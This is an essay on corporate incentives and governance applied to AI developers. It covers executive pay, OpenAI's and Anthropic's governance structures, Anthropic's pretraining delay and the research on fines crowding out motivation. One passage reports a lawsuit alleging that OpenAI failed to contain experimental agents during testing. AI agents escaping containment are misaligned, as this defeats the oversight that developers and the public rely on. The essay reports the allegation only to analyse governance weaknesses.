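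Options also gave executives a reason to manipulate dates and accounts. Randall Heron and Erik Lie (2009) estimated that companies backdated or otherwise manipulated about one in seven option grants to top executives between 1996 and 2005, typically by picking a past day when the share price was low. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives, and about 80% said they would cut spending on things like research and maintenance to meet an earnings target. Investors see the earnings straight away but may not learn about the neglected maintenance for years.

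Even if nobody cheats, paying executives in shares only gives them the incentives the company already has. In the safety-test example, a firm under no legal duty saves $2.4m by skipping the test. A chief executive with the 1990 link gains $7,800 from that decision, and one who owns 2% of the firm gains $48,000. If the law adds an expected fine of $3m, skipping the test costs the firm $0.6m and the executive with the 2% stake $12,000. Tying executives more closely to shareholders therefore helps the public if the law has made safety profitable, but otherwise does harm.

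Banks before the 2008 financial crisis may have been an example of the harmful case, since taxpayers bear part of the loss when a large bank fails. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz (2011) found no evidence that banks did better in the crisis when their chief executives' incentives were more closely aligned with shareholders' interests, and some evidence that they did worse.

A company can instead pay executives for safety, but it then has to measure safety. The drilling company Transocean gave its executives safety bonuses for 2010, the year in which an explosion on its Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people. Transocean's rate of recorded incidents had been low, and it called 2010 its best year for safety.

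### Limits on bankers' pay

In 2014, after the crisis, the European Union capped bankers' bonuses at the amount of their fixed pay, or twice that if shareholders agreed. This reduced what bankers could gain from taking risks, but gave them no new reason to be careful. Stefano Colonnello, Michael Koetter and Konstantin Wagner (2023) found that banks raised executives' fixed pay to compensate. The researchers found no reduction in the banks' risk-taking, although they describe this evidence as only suggestive. Britain kept the cap after leaving the EU but abolished it in 2023, partly because a bank can't easily cut fixed pay in a bad year.

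Deferral and clawback are meant to give them that reason. From 2016, Britain made the most senior bankers wait up to seven years for part of their bonuses, and let banks reclaim bonuses for at least as long if misconduct came to light. These rules suit harms that appear slowly, because a banker who is paid in full in the first year loses nothing if a loan fails in the fourth.

Deferred pay and clawbacks can also have side effects. Florian Hoffmann, Roman Inderst and Marcus Opp (2022) showed in a model that moderate deferral can make managers more careful but very long deferral backfires, because banks change the rest of the contract in response. Clawbacks apply only to conduct that somebody can later identify as wrong. Lilian Chan and colleagues (2015) studied American companies that had voluntarily adopted clawbacks for misstated accounts. Their managers manipulated the accounts less, but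 did more to raise reported earnings by changing the business itself, for example by cutting research.

### What directors may consider

Directors are supposed to look after a company's interests even when its executives don't. In Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. Weiss argues in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that the fear that these duties forbid directors to put safety before profit is largely overstated. Directors may spend money on safety whenever they can plausibly say that it will benefit shareholders in the long run, and courts rarely second-guess them. Investors in start-ups also seldom sue, because a reputation for suing would hurt them.

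Giving directors more freedom to consider employees, customers and local communities may not change much. Most American states have passed laws since the 1980s that already allow it. Lucian Bebchuk, Kobi Kastiel and Roberto Tallarita, in *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), examined more than 100 sales of companies to private equity buyers under such laws. The directors negotiated gains for shareholders, and often for executives and themselves, but obtained little for anyone else.

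A public benefit corporation goes further because its directors must balance different interests, not just may. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, lists three: shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

Delaware law makes this duty hard to enforce. Only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue over the balance, and they need at least 2% of the shares, or $2m worth in a listed company. Directors who are informed and have no personal stake in a decision satisfy the duty as long as someone of sound judgement would approve of it. Shareholders can also vote to give up the status. Elon Musk's AI company xAI began as a benefit corporation in Nevada, and CNBC reported in 2025 that it had dropped the status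 by May 2024.

Weiss concludes that special legal forms are unnecessary, since an ordinary company can write vetoes and protections for directors into its charter. But the legal form matters in at least one case, when a company is sold. Once the board of an ordinary Delaware company has decided to sell the company for cash, it must seek the best price, whereas the board of a benefit corporation could accept less from a buyer it considered safer. This might matter a great deal for a company with a dangerous technology, but only if its directors want to choose the safer buyer.

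### Who appoints the directors

A company can try to get such directors by changing who chooses them. OpenAI and Anthropic gave control to people with no financial stake in the business, whom Weiss calls "Alignment Stewards". From 2019 a nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI's business, and a majority of that board held no shares in it. In 2023 Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees would gradually gain the power to elect most of Anthropic's directors. This arrangement is value alignment if the stewards want what the public wants.

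There is good evidence outside AI that owners' aims affect conduct customers can't easily observe. Atul Gupta, Sabrina Howell and colleagues (2024) studied American nursing homes bought by private equity funds, which have a strong incentive to raise profits quickly. Deaths among short-stay patients rose by about a tenth, and the homes employed fewer nurses. The study shows that a stronger profit motive can do harm, but not that a controller without one would run an AI company well.

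One of Weiss's two objections to relying on stewards is that investors, staff and founders can have more power than the people with formal control. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Almost all the employees threatened to resign, Microsoft offered Altman a job, and investors considered writing off their stakes. Five days later the board took Altman back, and three of the four directors behind the dismissal lost their seats.

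Stewards may give in to an investor's threat even if they care only about the public. In an example from Weiss, adapted here to dollars, a product would do $5m more good than harm as it stands, or $15m more good than harm with an extra safety feature. An investor threatens to let the company fail unless it releases the product immediately, without the feature. The steward agrees because $5m is better than nothing, and society loses the $10m that the feature would have added. Only a steward who put safety above everything could ignore such threats, and that steward would also block products worth having.

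The threat works only if the steward believes it. An investor who lets the company fail loses its own stake, which is a lot to give up to avoid one safety feature. A company with plenty of cash is also harder to threaten. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141bn and still had $131bn of it. But it had also committed to spending about $800bn on computing, so it will need outside money for years. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, but Anthropic depends on both for computing power.

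The other objection is that well-meaning stewards may still be incompetent. They know less about the technology than the founders do, and may block a safe product because they wrongly suspect the founders of greed. Weiss thinks this matters most where the danger lies in how a system works, as with an AI that selects targets for nuclear missiles. For a music recommender that might narrow people's tastes, understanding society matters more than understanding the code.

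Anthropic's trustees fit this concern to some extent. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists a health charity's chief executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they make a good governance body but not an AI safety body. However, the trustees choose directors and don't review models, and they can hire experts. The founders' advantage should also shrink as a company grows and more of its staff understand the technology. OpenAI's nonprofit board includes Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning.

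The trust's formal control over Anthropic has limits too. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that before the company's stock market debut in November 2026, the trust elected four of the company's seven directors. One of those four seats was vacant in October, so the board could split three to three, and the chief executive would then have the deciding vote. The trust agreement is not public, but Anthropic has said a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent.

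Since the debut, the trust still elects most of the directors, but a single share belonging to the seven founders carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders' share pays nothing, so their votes no longer depend on how much of the company they own. Each founder also holds about 240m ordinary shares, roughly 1.4% of the company, and has pledged to give away 80% of their holdings. Each would then gain about $2.80 for every $1,000 that shareholders gain, slightly less than the rate Jensen and Murphy complained of in 1990. But if the company were worth $1tn, a 1% rise in its value would earn each founder $28m.

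### Caps on profit

OpenAI also capped what its owners could gain. Its first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything above the caps was to go to the nonprofit. OpenAI said the caps were meant to share the wealth from advanced AI widely and to make investors and employees less inclined to put profit before safety.

Weiss doubts that caps achieve the second aim, because many investors in AI have other ways to benefit. Deals involving corporate investors supplied 89.7% of the money that went into generative AI start-ups in 2023, up to mid-October. In a survey of 79 corporate venture funds, only 11% put financial returns ahead of strategic aims such as early access to technology. A cloud company that invests in an AI developer may profit mainly by selling it computing power, and the cap does not limit that profit. Individuals can have similar interests. Press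 reports said that OpenAI had done or discussed business with companies in which Altman held a stake.

A cap can also make investors oppose safety measures that would be profitable on average. Suppose an investor's stake is capped at $100m and is certain to be worth that much. A safety feature would cost money but might win customers, so without the cap it would make the stake worth either $80m or $140m, with equal probability. The investor would then expect to gain $10m from the feature, but with the cap they would expect to lose $10m, because the stake would be worth either $80m or $100m.

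The same arithmetic makes a capped investor avoid reckless gambles. If rushing out a product would make the stake worth either nothing or $250m, an uncapped investor who doesn't mind risk would expect to gain $25m, while a capped one would expect to lose $50m. A cap therefore discourages financial risks in general, and whether this helps the public depends on whether safety is the financial gamble or the prudent choice. The cap has no effect if nobody expects returns to reach it.

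Weiss also warns that unusual structures can drive away money and talent. Venture capitalists count on a few huge successes to pay for many failures, so a cap on returns removes the gains they need most. Of more than 50,000 venture investments between 2013 and 2019, only about 700 went to benefit corporations. Weiss thinks a few elite companies can overcome these disadvantages but the typical start-up can't, and therefore opposes making such structures a general standard. A law could avoid this problem by applying only to the few companies that train the most powerful models, which are also the most likely to cause a catastrophe.

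### How OpenAI's purpose changed

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a benefit corporation and give the nonprofit a large shareholding in place of control. Critics, including three Nobel laureates, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had influence because they supervise charities, to stop the plan. OpenAI revised it in May 2025 and completed the restructuring that October, after both attorneys general had agreed not to object.

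The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the directors of the new company, OpenAI Group. It received about 26% of the shares, and Microsoft received about 27%. Owners now hold ordinary stock whose value rises with the company's success, so the profit caps appear to be gone. But critics cited by Weiss say OpenAI has not disclosed the details.

The attorneys general attached conditions. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the foundation's board can require safety measures and halt the release of a model. The committee's chair, Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a member of that board. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general of major changes to its governance.

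The first condition goes further than ordinary benefit corporation law, which requires directors to balance safety against profit. It is also unusual because public officials, as well as shareholders, can invoke an agreement. But it constrains what directors may consider, which is hard to check, since a director who wants a profitable release can say that the mission requires it. At the time of the restructuring, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely overseeing their own decisions. The attorneys general gave the foundation a year to appoint at least two directors who were not on the company's board.

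California's lawsuit of November 2026 suggests another weakness. If its allegations are right, OpenAI failed to contain experimental agents about nine months after its directors accepted a duty to put the mission first. A power to halt releases does little about tests run before any release. The duty also binds only the directors, so it helps only if the company's routines alert them to such risks.

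### Anthropic's delay

In November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, for safety reasons, although no law required it to. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company wanted time to align the model better and to improve security around its weights, the numbers that make up a model and that a thief could copy. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more powerful models to projects such as alignment.

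The delay probably has little effect on how soon AI becomes dangerous. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate of two to three days, which the forecasters think is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The forecasters expect a larger effect from a second measure, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Keeping to this wait throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

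These estimates concern the benefit to the public, but an action that benefits the public only slightly can still hurt the company. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, when a company might be especially eager to please investors. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had interpreted the company's filing to mean that it would not slow down on its own. The delay is therefore some evidence against the view that a listed company will always put speed first.

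The pause is weaker evidence that Anthropic's managers share the public's aims. A purely commercial company might have done the same, because better security protects its most valuable asset. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also describes how responsible practices attract recruits and sometimes customers, which pushes rivals to copy them. This "Race to the Top" works through incentives, whatever Anthropic's motives are. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished training one set of models and would have paused anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would probably lead someone to blow the whistle. Evaluators inside the company could check whether the pause was real, but not why the managers chose it. A longer delay while a rival took Anthropic's customers would reveal more about the managers' motives.

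Some legal scholars worry that voluntary restraint like this makes governments less likely to regulate. Kovvali, in *Stark Choices for Corporate Reform*, disputes this and argues that companies which reform themselves may stop resisting regulation or even support it. Amodei's essay fits that argument, since he asks for a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block dangerous models. Such a law would also slow Anthropic's competitors, so Anthropic could benefit commercially from supporting it.

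The delay also doesn't show that Anthropic's legal structure works. An ordinary Delaware board could have justified the same delay as protecting the company's long-term value. Amodei is a founder as well as the chief executive, so the decision may have come more from the founders' views than from the trust or the company's charter. The founders' special share lapses once the group that holds it has included fewer than three founders for 90 days. Decisions to delay a model after that would be better evidence of whether the trust can preserve the company's purpose without them.

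## Can rules change why people comply?

Rules on pay and ownership change who runs a company and what they stand to gain. A law would affect motives more directly if people obeyed it because they accepted the law itself or had come to agree with its purpose. Legal philosophers have disagreed for more than a century about how much of the law's influence comes from these motives.

### The bad man and the puzzled man

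In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised law students to look at the law as a "bad man" would. The bad man cares only about what the courts will do to him, not about right and wrong. To him, a fine is the same as a tax of equal size, and a duty to keep a contract is a prediction that he will have to pay damages if he breaks it. Holmes wanted lawyers to predict accurately what courts would do, and he did not claim that most people think like the bad man.

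The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that this view leaves out how many people actually use the law. An outside observer sees a red traffic light as a sign that drivers will probably stop, but the drivers treat it as a reason to stop and criticise anyone who doesn't. Hart called the drivers' attitude the internal point of view. He asked why lawyers should think only about the bad man and not about the "puzzled man", who is willing to do what the law requires if someone tells him what that is.

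People can accept a law without sharing its aim. Hart thought they could accept rules out of habit, concern for others, long-term self-interest or a wish to do what everyone else does. Accepting a law therefore falls short of value alignment, and the three tests help to show where. In the safety-test example, a bad man runs the $4m test only if skipping it would cost him more. A manager who accepts the law runs it properly even when inspectors couldn't tell the difference, and keeps doing so after the agency loses its inspectors, because the law still requires it. But if an engineer finds a danger that the law doesn't mention, this manager has no rule to follow, and only a manager who cares about preventing the accident has a reason to investigate.

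Both kinds of people exist. Regulators need to know how many there are of each, and whether a fine can turn one kind into the other.

### Do incentives leave other motives alone?

Principal-agent theory takes preferences as given, so it assumes that an incentive such as a fine changes what an action costs but leaves people's other reasons for it as strong as before. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, call this the separability assumption. They call these other reasons "social preferences", which include generosity, fairness and a sense of duty.

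Their model relaxes the assumption. Suppose people can contribute to a public project, and each person's social preferences are worth *v* per unit contributed. If the government adds a subsidy of *s* per unit, those preferences become worth

*v*(1 + *c* + *ms*)

Here *c* is the effect of having any subsidy at all, and *m* is the effect of making it larger. If both are zero, separability holds. If both are negative, the subsidy crowds out social preferences. If both are positive, it strengthens them, which economists call crowding in.

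If *c* is negative enough, a fine can be worse than no fine. Suppose the managers in the safety-test example would give up $2.5m of the firm's money to protect their neighbours. Skipping the test would save only $2.4m, so they run it even if no law requires it. If a fine of any size removes their concern for the neighbours, and inspectors visit one firm in ten, every fine below $24m makes them stop testing. If the fine only halves their concern, to $1.25m, a fine of $11.5m is enough to keep them testing.

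A fine that eliminates the managers' concern should either be raised to $24m or never have been introduced, so the loss of concern isn't in itself a reason for governments to use smaller fines. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes compare the regulator to a doctor who may respond with a stronger dose when a treatment works less well than expected.

Many people behave as the model describes. Irlenbusch and Ruchala (2008) had 192 German students play a game in which purely selfish players would contribute 25 units to a common fund. The students contributed 37 on average. With a large bonus for the highest contributor, selfish players would have contributed 50, and the students contributed 53. The bonus raised contributions, but the students' generosity, measured as what they gave beyond the selfish amount, fell from 12 units to 3.

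Bowles and Polanía-Reyes surveyed 50 experiments, with more than 26,000 participants from 36 countries, and found that separability often failed. They sorted the cases of crowding out by four mechanisms. The shares in the table overlap because some experiments fit more than one mechanism.

| Mechanism | Share of experiments | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad news: the incentive reveals something unwelcome about whoever chose it | 29% | Players returned much less money to an investor who threatened a fine in order to take most of the gains |
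| Moral disengagement: the incentive makes a moral matter look like a business one | 49% | Parents treat a fine for lateness as the price of a service |
| Control aversion: people resent losing their autonomy | 25% | Toddlers helped an adult 40% less often after receiving toys for helping |
| Learning: exposure to incentives changes motives for longer | 18% | Players contributed 20% less after experimenters removed a compulsory minimum than before they introduced it |

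Learning matters most if enforcement lapses. If a fine suppresses people's concern only while it is in force, repealing it restores their earlier conduct. If people have learned not to care, repeal leaves the public worse off than if the fine had never existed. Experiments of an hour or two can't show a lasting change in anyone's values, as Bowles and Polanía-Reyes acknowledge, so the evidence for learning is only suggestive.

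The survey also doesn't show how common crowding out is in real economies. Nearly all the experiments are games about sharing or cooperating, in which people have social preferences that incentives can crowd out. A fine can't have this effect on a firm that never cared about its neighbours.

In 31% of the experiments, incentives strengthened social preferences. Juan Camilo Cárdenas ran one of these with Colombian villagers who depended on shared natural resources. In a game about such a resource, they took 44% less than self-interest would predict. The gap grew to 55% when Cárdenas announced the ideal amount to take and added a small fine for exceeding it, so the fine seems to have reminded them of their obligation as well as penalizing them for ignoring it. At Hokkaido University in Japan, players cooperated more when they knew that others would be penalized for not cooperating, even though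 they faced no penalty themselves. They were apparently willing to do their share as long as nobody could exploit them.

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes conclude that the damage comes from what an incentive means to people rather than from money itself. In the investor game, threatening a fine did great harm when the investor demanded most of the gains, but made little difference when the demand left the other player at least half. They advise governments to make sure people understand that a fine serves a purpose they are likely to support.

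### The day-care fine

The most famous evidence for crowding out comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at four o'clock, and when parents came late a teacher had to wait with the child. For the first four weeks, the centres only recorded late pick-ups. Six of them, chosen at random, then posted notice of a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child whose parents came more than ten minutes late. They withdrew the fine after 12 weeks, and the centres kept recording late pick-ups for another four.

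| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

After daycare centres introduced a fine for lateness, parents came late more often. Gneezy and Rustichini's first explanation doesn't assume that anyone felt guilty. The contract didn't say what would happen to parents who were often late. A strict owner might expel the child, while a lenient one would at most charge a fee. Parents who didn't know which kind of owner they had were careful not to come late too often. They learned from the fine that the owner was lenient. Since a babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour, 10 shekels was also a good price. When the fine ended, parents still knew that nothing worse would happen, so they kept coming late. Gneezy and Rustichini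 also suggest the explanation people usually repeat, that parents felt bad about keeping the teacher waiting until the fine let them pay for it.

This explanation accounts for the final four weeks better than the one based on guilt. If the fine had replaced guilt with a price, parents should have begun to feel guilty again once the fine was removed. To explain why they didn't, Gneezy and Rustichini have to assume an extra social norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity". They conclude that their data can't refute either explanation.

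If the parents were only responding to information, they were bad men in Holmes's sense from the start, and the fine changed their expectations, not their motives. The study would then show that a small, certain penalty can deter less than a vague threat. A law with a low maximum fine could have the same effect on firms that had previously feared something worse.

Later evidence makes it doubtful that fines for lateness generally backfire. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the Haifa situation to people recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. In their initial results, the fine reduced the lateness respondents expected of themselves and didn't change their moral view of it. However, the respondents were only imagining the situation.

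In January 2013, the French city of Asnières-sur-Seine began fining parents who collected children late from its 32 after-school centres. The fine ranged from €1 to €10 per quarter of an hour, depending on family income, and the city could exclude the children of parents who were persistently late. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) estimates that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013. The city had spent a year designing the scheme with a working group that included parents and staff. It told parents about the trouble that lateness caused employees with families of their own, not about the cost to the city.

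The French evidence is weaker than the Israeli evidence because there was no control group, and only 11 centres had usable records for 2012. Across those 11, late pick-ups fell by 42% between the first five months of 2012 and the same months of 2013, although they rose in three of the centres. Staff may have recorded lateness less carefully before anyone had to pay for it, in which case the true fall was larger.

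Deschamps and Pénin credit the consultation, the reasons given to parents and the tougher fine, but their data can't separate the effects of the three. A well-off family that was an hour late owed €40, which might have been enough to deter lateness without any consultation. The threat of exclusion also kept parents unsure about the worst that could happen, so the French result fits the idea that the Haifa parents had learned they had nothing to fear, though neither case provides much evidence about guilt.

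### The hidden costs of control

Control can also provoke people when they lose nothing by it. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) reports an experiment in which one participant, the agent, had 120 points and could give some to another, the principal, who received double the amount given. The principal first chose whether to leave the agent free or require a minimum gift. A selfish agent gives nothing when free and 10 points when the minimum is 10, so a principal who expects selfishness should always set the minimum.

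Most agents gave less when the principal set a minimum. With a minimum of 5, they gave 12 points on average, compared with 25 when there was no minimum. The extra points from selfish agents made up for what the others held back only when the minimum was 20. Many of the agents who gave less said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom. Most principals seem to have expected this, as fewer than a third set a minimum when the one available was 5 or 10.

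Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the experiment three times with 364 students, twice in Jena, Germany, and once in Trento, Italy. They used almost identical instructions but got much smaller effects.

| Average points given | Free choice | Minimum of 5 | Free choice | Minimum of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falk and Kosfeld | 25.1 | 12.2 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
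| Jena, first repetition | 16.7 | 13.8 | 13.8 | 14.7 |
| Trento | 11.2 | 12.1 | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| Jena, second repetition | 20.5 | 15.5 | 16.0 | 13.8 |

In every group, some people resented control. In Trento, 29% of agents gave less when the minimum was 5, compared with 64% in the original experiment. Still, the loss from these agents rarely outweighed the extra that the minimum made selfish agents give. But in a version where Ploner and colleagues paid everyone the same whatever they did, the loss was larger than the gain. People seem readier to punish control when it costs them nothing, so surveys about imaginary bosses may exaggerate how much control demotivates real employees.

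People's reaction to control also depends on the reason for it. In one of Falk and Kosfeld's variations, the negative effect disappeared when the experimenters, not the principal, imposed the minimum. Schnedler and Vadovic (2007), in *Legitimacy of Control*, tested two other reasons why agents might accept a minimum. In their basic version, 37% of agents gave less when controlled. In the second version, a computer that always gave as little as possible had a 50% chance of replacing the agent, so the principal had a reason to set a minimum that didn't insult the agent. Only 9% of agents then gave less when controlled. In the third version, the minimum stopped agents from taking points that already belonged to the principal, and 11% gave less when controlled.

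A safety law resembles these milder versions because it applies to every firm in the industry, including the worst, and protects other people from harm. A manager has less reason to take it personally than an employee whose boss reads their emails. An inspector who singles out one firm without explanation might still provoke resentment. Schnedler and Vadovic also found, as Ploner and colleagues did, that control didn't reduce the principal's income even in the basic version.

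People's experience of government may also affect how they respond to control. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020), in *State Coercion and Control Aversion*, ran a similar game online with 721 working Germans. Those from West Germany reacted more negatively to control than those from the East, where the communist state had watched and restricted its citizens for four decades. The difference was significant only among people born before 1980, and those who had since moved between regions still behaved like people from the region they had left. East and West Germans gave similar amounts when nobody controlled them. The East German state may have taught its citizens to tolerate control, but it doesn't seem to have made them more or less generous.

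### Why people accept a law

Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) is the best-known case from outside the laboratory that acceptance matters more than fear. Tyler, a psychologist, and his team interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about everyday offences such as speeding, littering and shoplifting, and 804 of them again a year later. People who thought the authorities were legitimate, meaning that they felt obliged to obey them, reported breaking the law less often. The perceived risk of punishment made little difference by comparison. Whether people saw the authorities as legitimate depended largely on whether the police and courts had treated them fairly, for example by listening to them and being impartial, and less on whether they had won their case.

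If Tyler is right, a regulator can improve conduct that it can't observe by treating people fairly. But the interviews relied on what people said about themselves, and law-abiding people may simply think better of the police. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed the research in 2017 and concluded that it had not yet shown that fair treatment causes people to obey the law.

Experiments can at least rule out that kind of reverse causation. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe one in which Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld (2006) had Swiss students contribute to a common fund. A mild penalty for not contributing had no significant effect when the experimenters imposed it, but compliance rose considerably when the students had voted for the same penalty. Voting may have made the penalty legitimate, but the students also learned from the result that most of the others meant to contribute, which would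 encourage anyone willing to cooperate but afraid of being exploited.

Legal scholars who hold expressive theories of law think legislation often works through the messages it sends. Richard McAdams, in *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015), describes two ways in which a law can change behaviour without any penalty. People can learn from it which of several arrangements to expect from others, such as driving on the left. They can also learn about facts or attitudes. A ban on smoking in restaurants, for example, is a sign to smokers that other diners disapprove, and it gives those diners the confidence to complain. In both cases people change their behaviour because their beliefs have changed, though they may want the same things as before.

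Other expressive theorists make the stronger claim that law can change people's values. The economist Albert Hirschman thought a main purpose of public laws was to stigmatise antisocial behaviour and so influence what citizens value. He criticised fellow economists for trying to make such behaviour expensive instead of declaring it wrong.

Ireland's tax on plastic bags may be a case where a rule changed why people comply. In 2002, after a substantial publicity campaign, the government introduced a charge of 15 cents a bag, and within two weeks plastic bag use fell by 94%. Carrying one reportedly became embarrassing. Shoppers choose a bag deliberately and in front of everyone in the queue. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes contrast the tax with Haifa's fine for late parents, where the notice gave no moral reason for the fine and few other parents would see who was late.

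Ireland introduced its bag tax and its campaign together, so we can't tell from the Irish figures whether people responded to a new norm or to the price. Tatiana Homonoff (2018) found that a five-cent tax on bags near Washington, DC, greatly reduced their use, while a five-cent bonus for bringing one's own bag had almost no effect. Homonoff explains the difference by people's tendency to dislike losing money more than they like gaining it, which would not require any change in their attitude to the environment.

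Voting in Switzerland makes it easier to separate the effect of a fine's message from the effect of its cost. When the authorities abolished a negligible fine for not voting, turnout fell significantly. When they made voting much easier by introducing postal ballots, turnout didn't change. Patricia Funk (2007) concluded that the fine had worked by signalling to citizens that voting was a duty. This is evidence that a law can support a norm, but it also suggests that compliance can fall when the law lapses, because many people apparently stopped voting once it was no longer a legal duty.

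A law may change what people think others believe well before it changes what they believe themselves. Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2017) surveyed Americans before and after the Supreme Court established a right to same-sex marriage in 2015. After the ruling, people thought public support was higher and still growing, but their own attitudes had not changed.

### From people to firms

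Almost all this evidence is about individuals acting for themselves. A firm's decisions involve several people, and the person who cares about the neighbours may not be the one who controls the budget. Groups also tend to act more selfishly than individuals, according to Gary Charness and Matthias Sutter's 2012 review of experiments. This could make firms less vulnerable to crowding out, since they would have less goodwill to lose, but also less responsive to appeals to duty.

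Robert Kagan and John Scholz described three kinds of firm in a 1984 essay. "Amoral calculators" obey the law only when the likely penalty outweighs the gain from breaking it. "Political citizens" usually obey but resist rules they find unreasonable. Incompetent firms break the law because nobody has organised compliance properly. Larger fines can deter the calculators, but they may antagonise the political citizens, and incompetent firms need advice more than threats.

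*Shades of Green* (2003), by Neil Gunningham, Kagan and Dorothy Thornton, examined what motivates firms by studying 14 pulp mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. All the mills had become much cleaner over the previous decades, and the largest improvements came from expensive equipment that regulators had required. No mill could easily afford to buy it long before its competitors. Regulation therefore explained most of the industry's progress, but not why some mills polluted less than others under similar rules.

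Social pressure and managers' attitudes helped explain why some mills performed better than others. Mills faced different amounts of pressure from neighbours, environmental groups and the press, which Gunningham and colleagues call the "social licence" to operate. Some spent money to reduce smells that were legal but drew complaints from local people. The researchers sorted managers into five types, from "laggards", who resented environmental rules, to "true believers", who thought protecting the environment was right as well as good for business. Mills with more committed managers generally performed better.

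The believers come closest to value alignment, and their mills went beyond what the law measured. But with only 14 mills, the researchers couldn't tell whether good attitudes caused good performance or whether managers of clean mills had learned to talk like believers. They also couldn't show that regulation had produced the attitudes. And the believers weren't willing to make large investments that would have left their mills at a serious disadvantage.

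A larger survey by the same three researchers, reported in 2005, suggests how deterrence and duty work together. Of the 233 American firms surveyed, 63% had taken some action after hearing about a penalty against another company. Most of these firms were already complying, for various reasons. News of a penalty usually reminded them to check that their own routines were working and reassured them that competitors who cheated would suffer for it, rather than frightening them. The Hokkaido students responded to penalties on other players in much the same way.

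In a second study of American pulp and paper mills, published in 2008, Shimshack and Ward found that when regulators fined one mill, others reduced their pollution, even those that normally discharged much less than the limit. If fines generally crowded out firms' willingness to do more than the law requires, these cleaner mills should have relaxed. They may simply have wanted a wider safety margin, because discharges vary from day to day and a bad week could put even a clean mill over the limit.

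Evidence from days without monitoring is less encouraging. Under American clean-air law, many monitoring stations used to take readings only once every six days, on dates published in advance. Eric Zou (2021) used satellite data to compare the air around these stations on monitored and unmonitored days, and found that it was significantly dirtier when the monitors were off. The gap was widest in places at risk of breaking the legal limit. Local governments, not just firms, seem to have contributed to the gap by issuing more pollution warnings on monitored days. But at least some of the people who controlled the pollution acted like Holmes's bad man, who cares only about the penalties for breaking the law.

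## Whose interests would a regulated company be aligned with?

Whether a company is aligned depends on who counts as its principal. A manager who lets a plant pollute on days without monitoring defies the purpose of the clean-air law but may serve the shareholders well. Most writers on regulation treat the public as the principal and the regulator as its representative, but both choices are open to dispute.

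### Is a regulated firm anybody's agent?

In law, an agent agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control, as an estate agent does for someone selling a house. A chemical company has made no such agreement with the regulator that inspects it. Nobody gave it a public task, and it already answers to its shareholders. A speed limit likewise restricts drivers without making them drive on the government's behalf. If regulation works this way, it only limits how people pursue their own aims, and "control" describes it better than "alignment".

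Economists define agency loosely. John Pratt and Richard Zeckhauser wrote in 1985 that an agency relationship arises whenever one person depends on another's action. By that definition, a chemical plant's neighbours are its principals, but a householder is also a burglar's principal, so the definition can't be used to determine what an agent owes anyone. *Trustworthy ML Regulation as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2025) treats the regulator as the principal and the developer of a machine-learning model as the agent. This is a reasonable way to study incentives, but it takes the regulator's aim as given.

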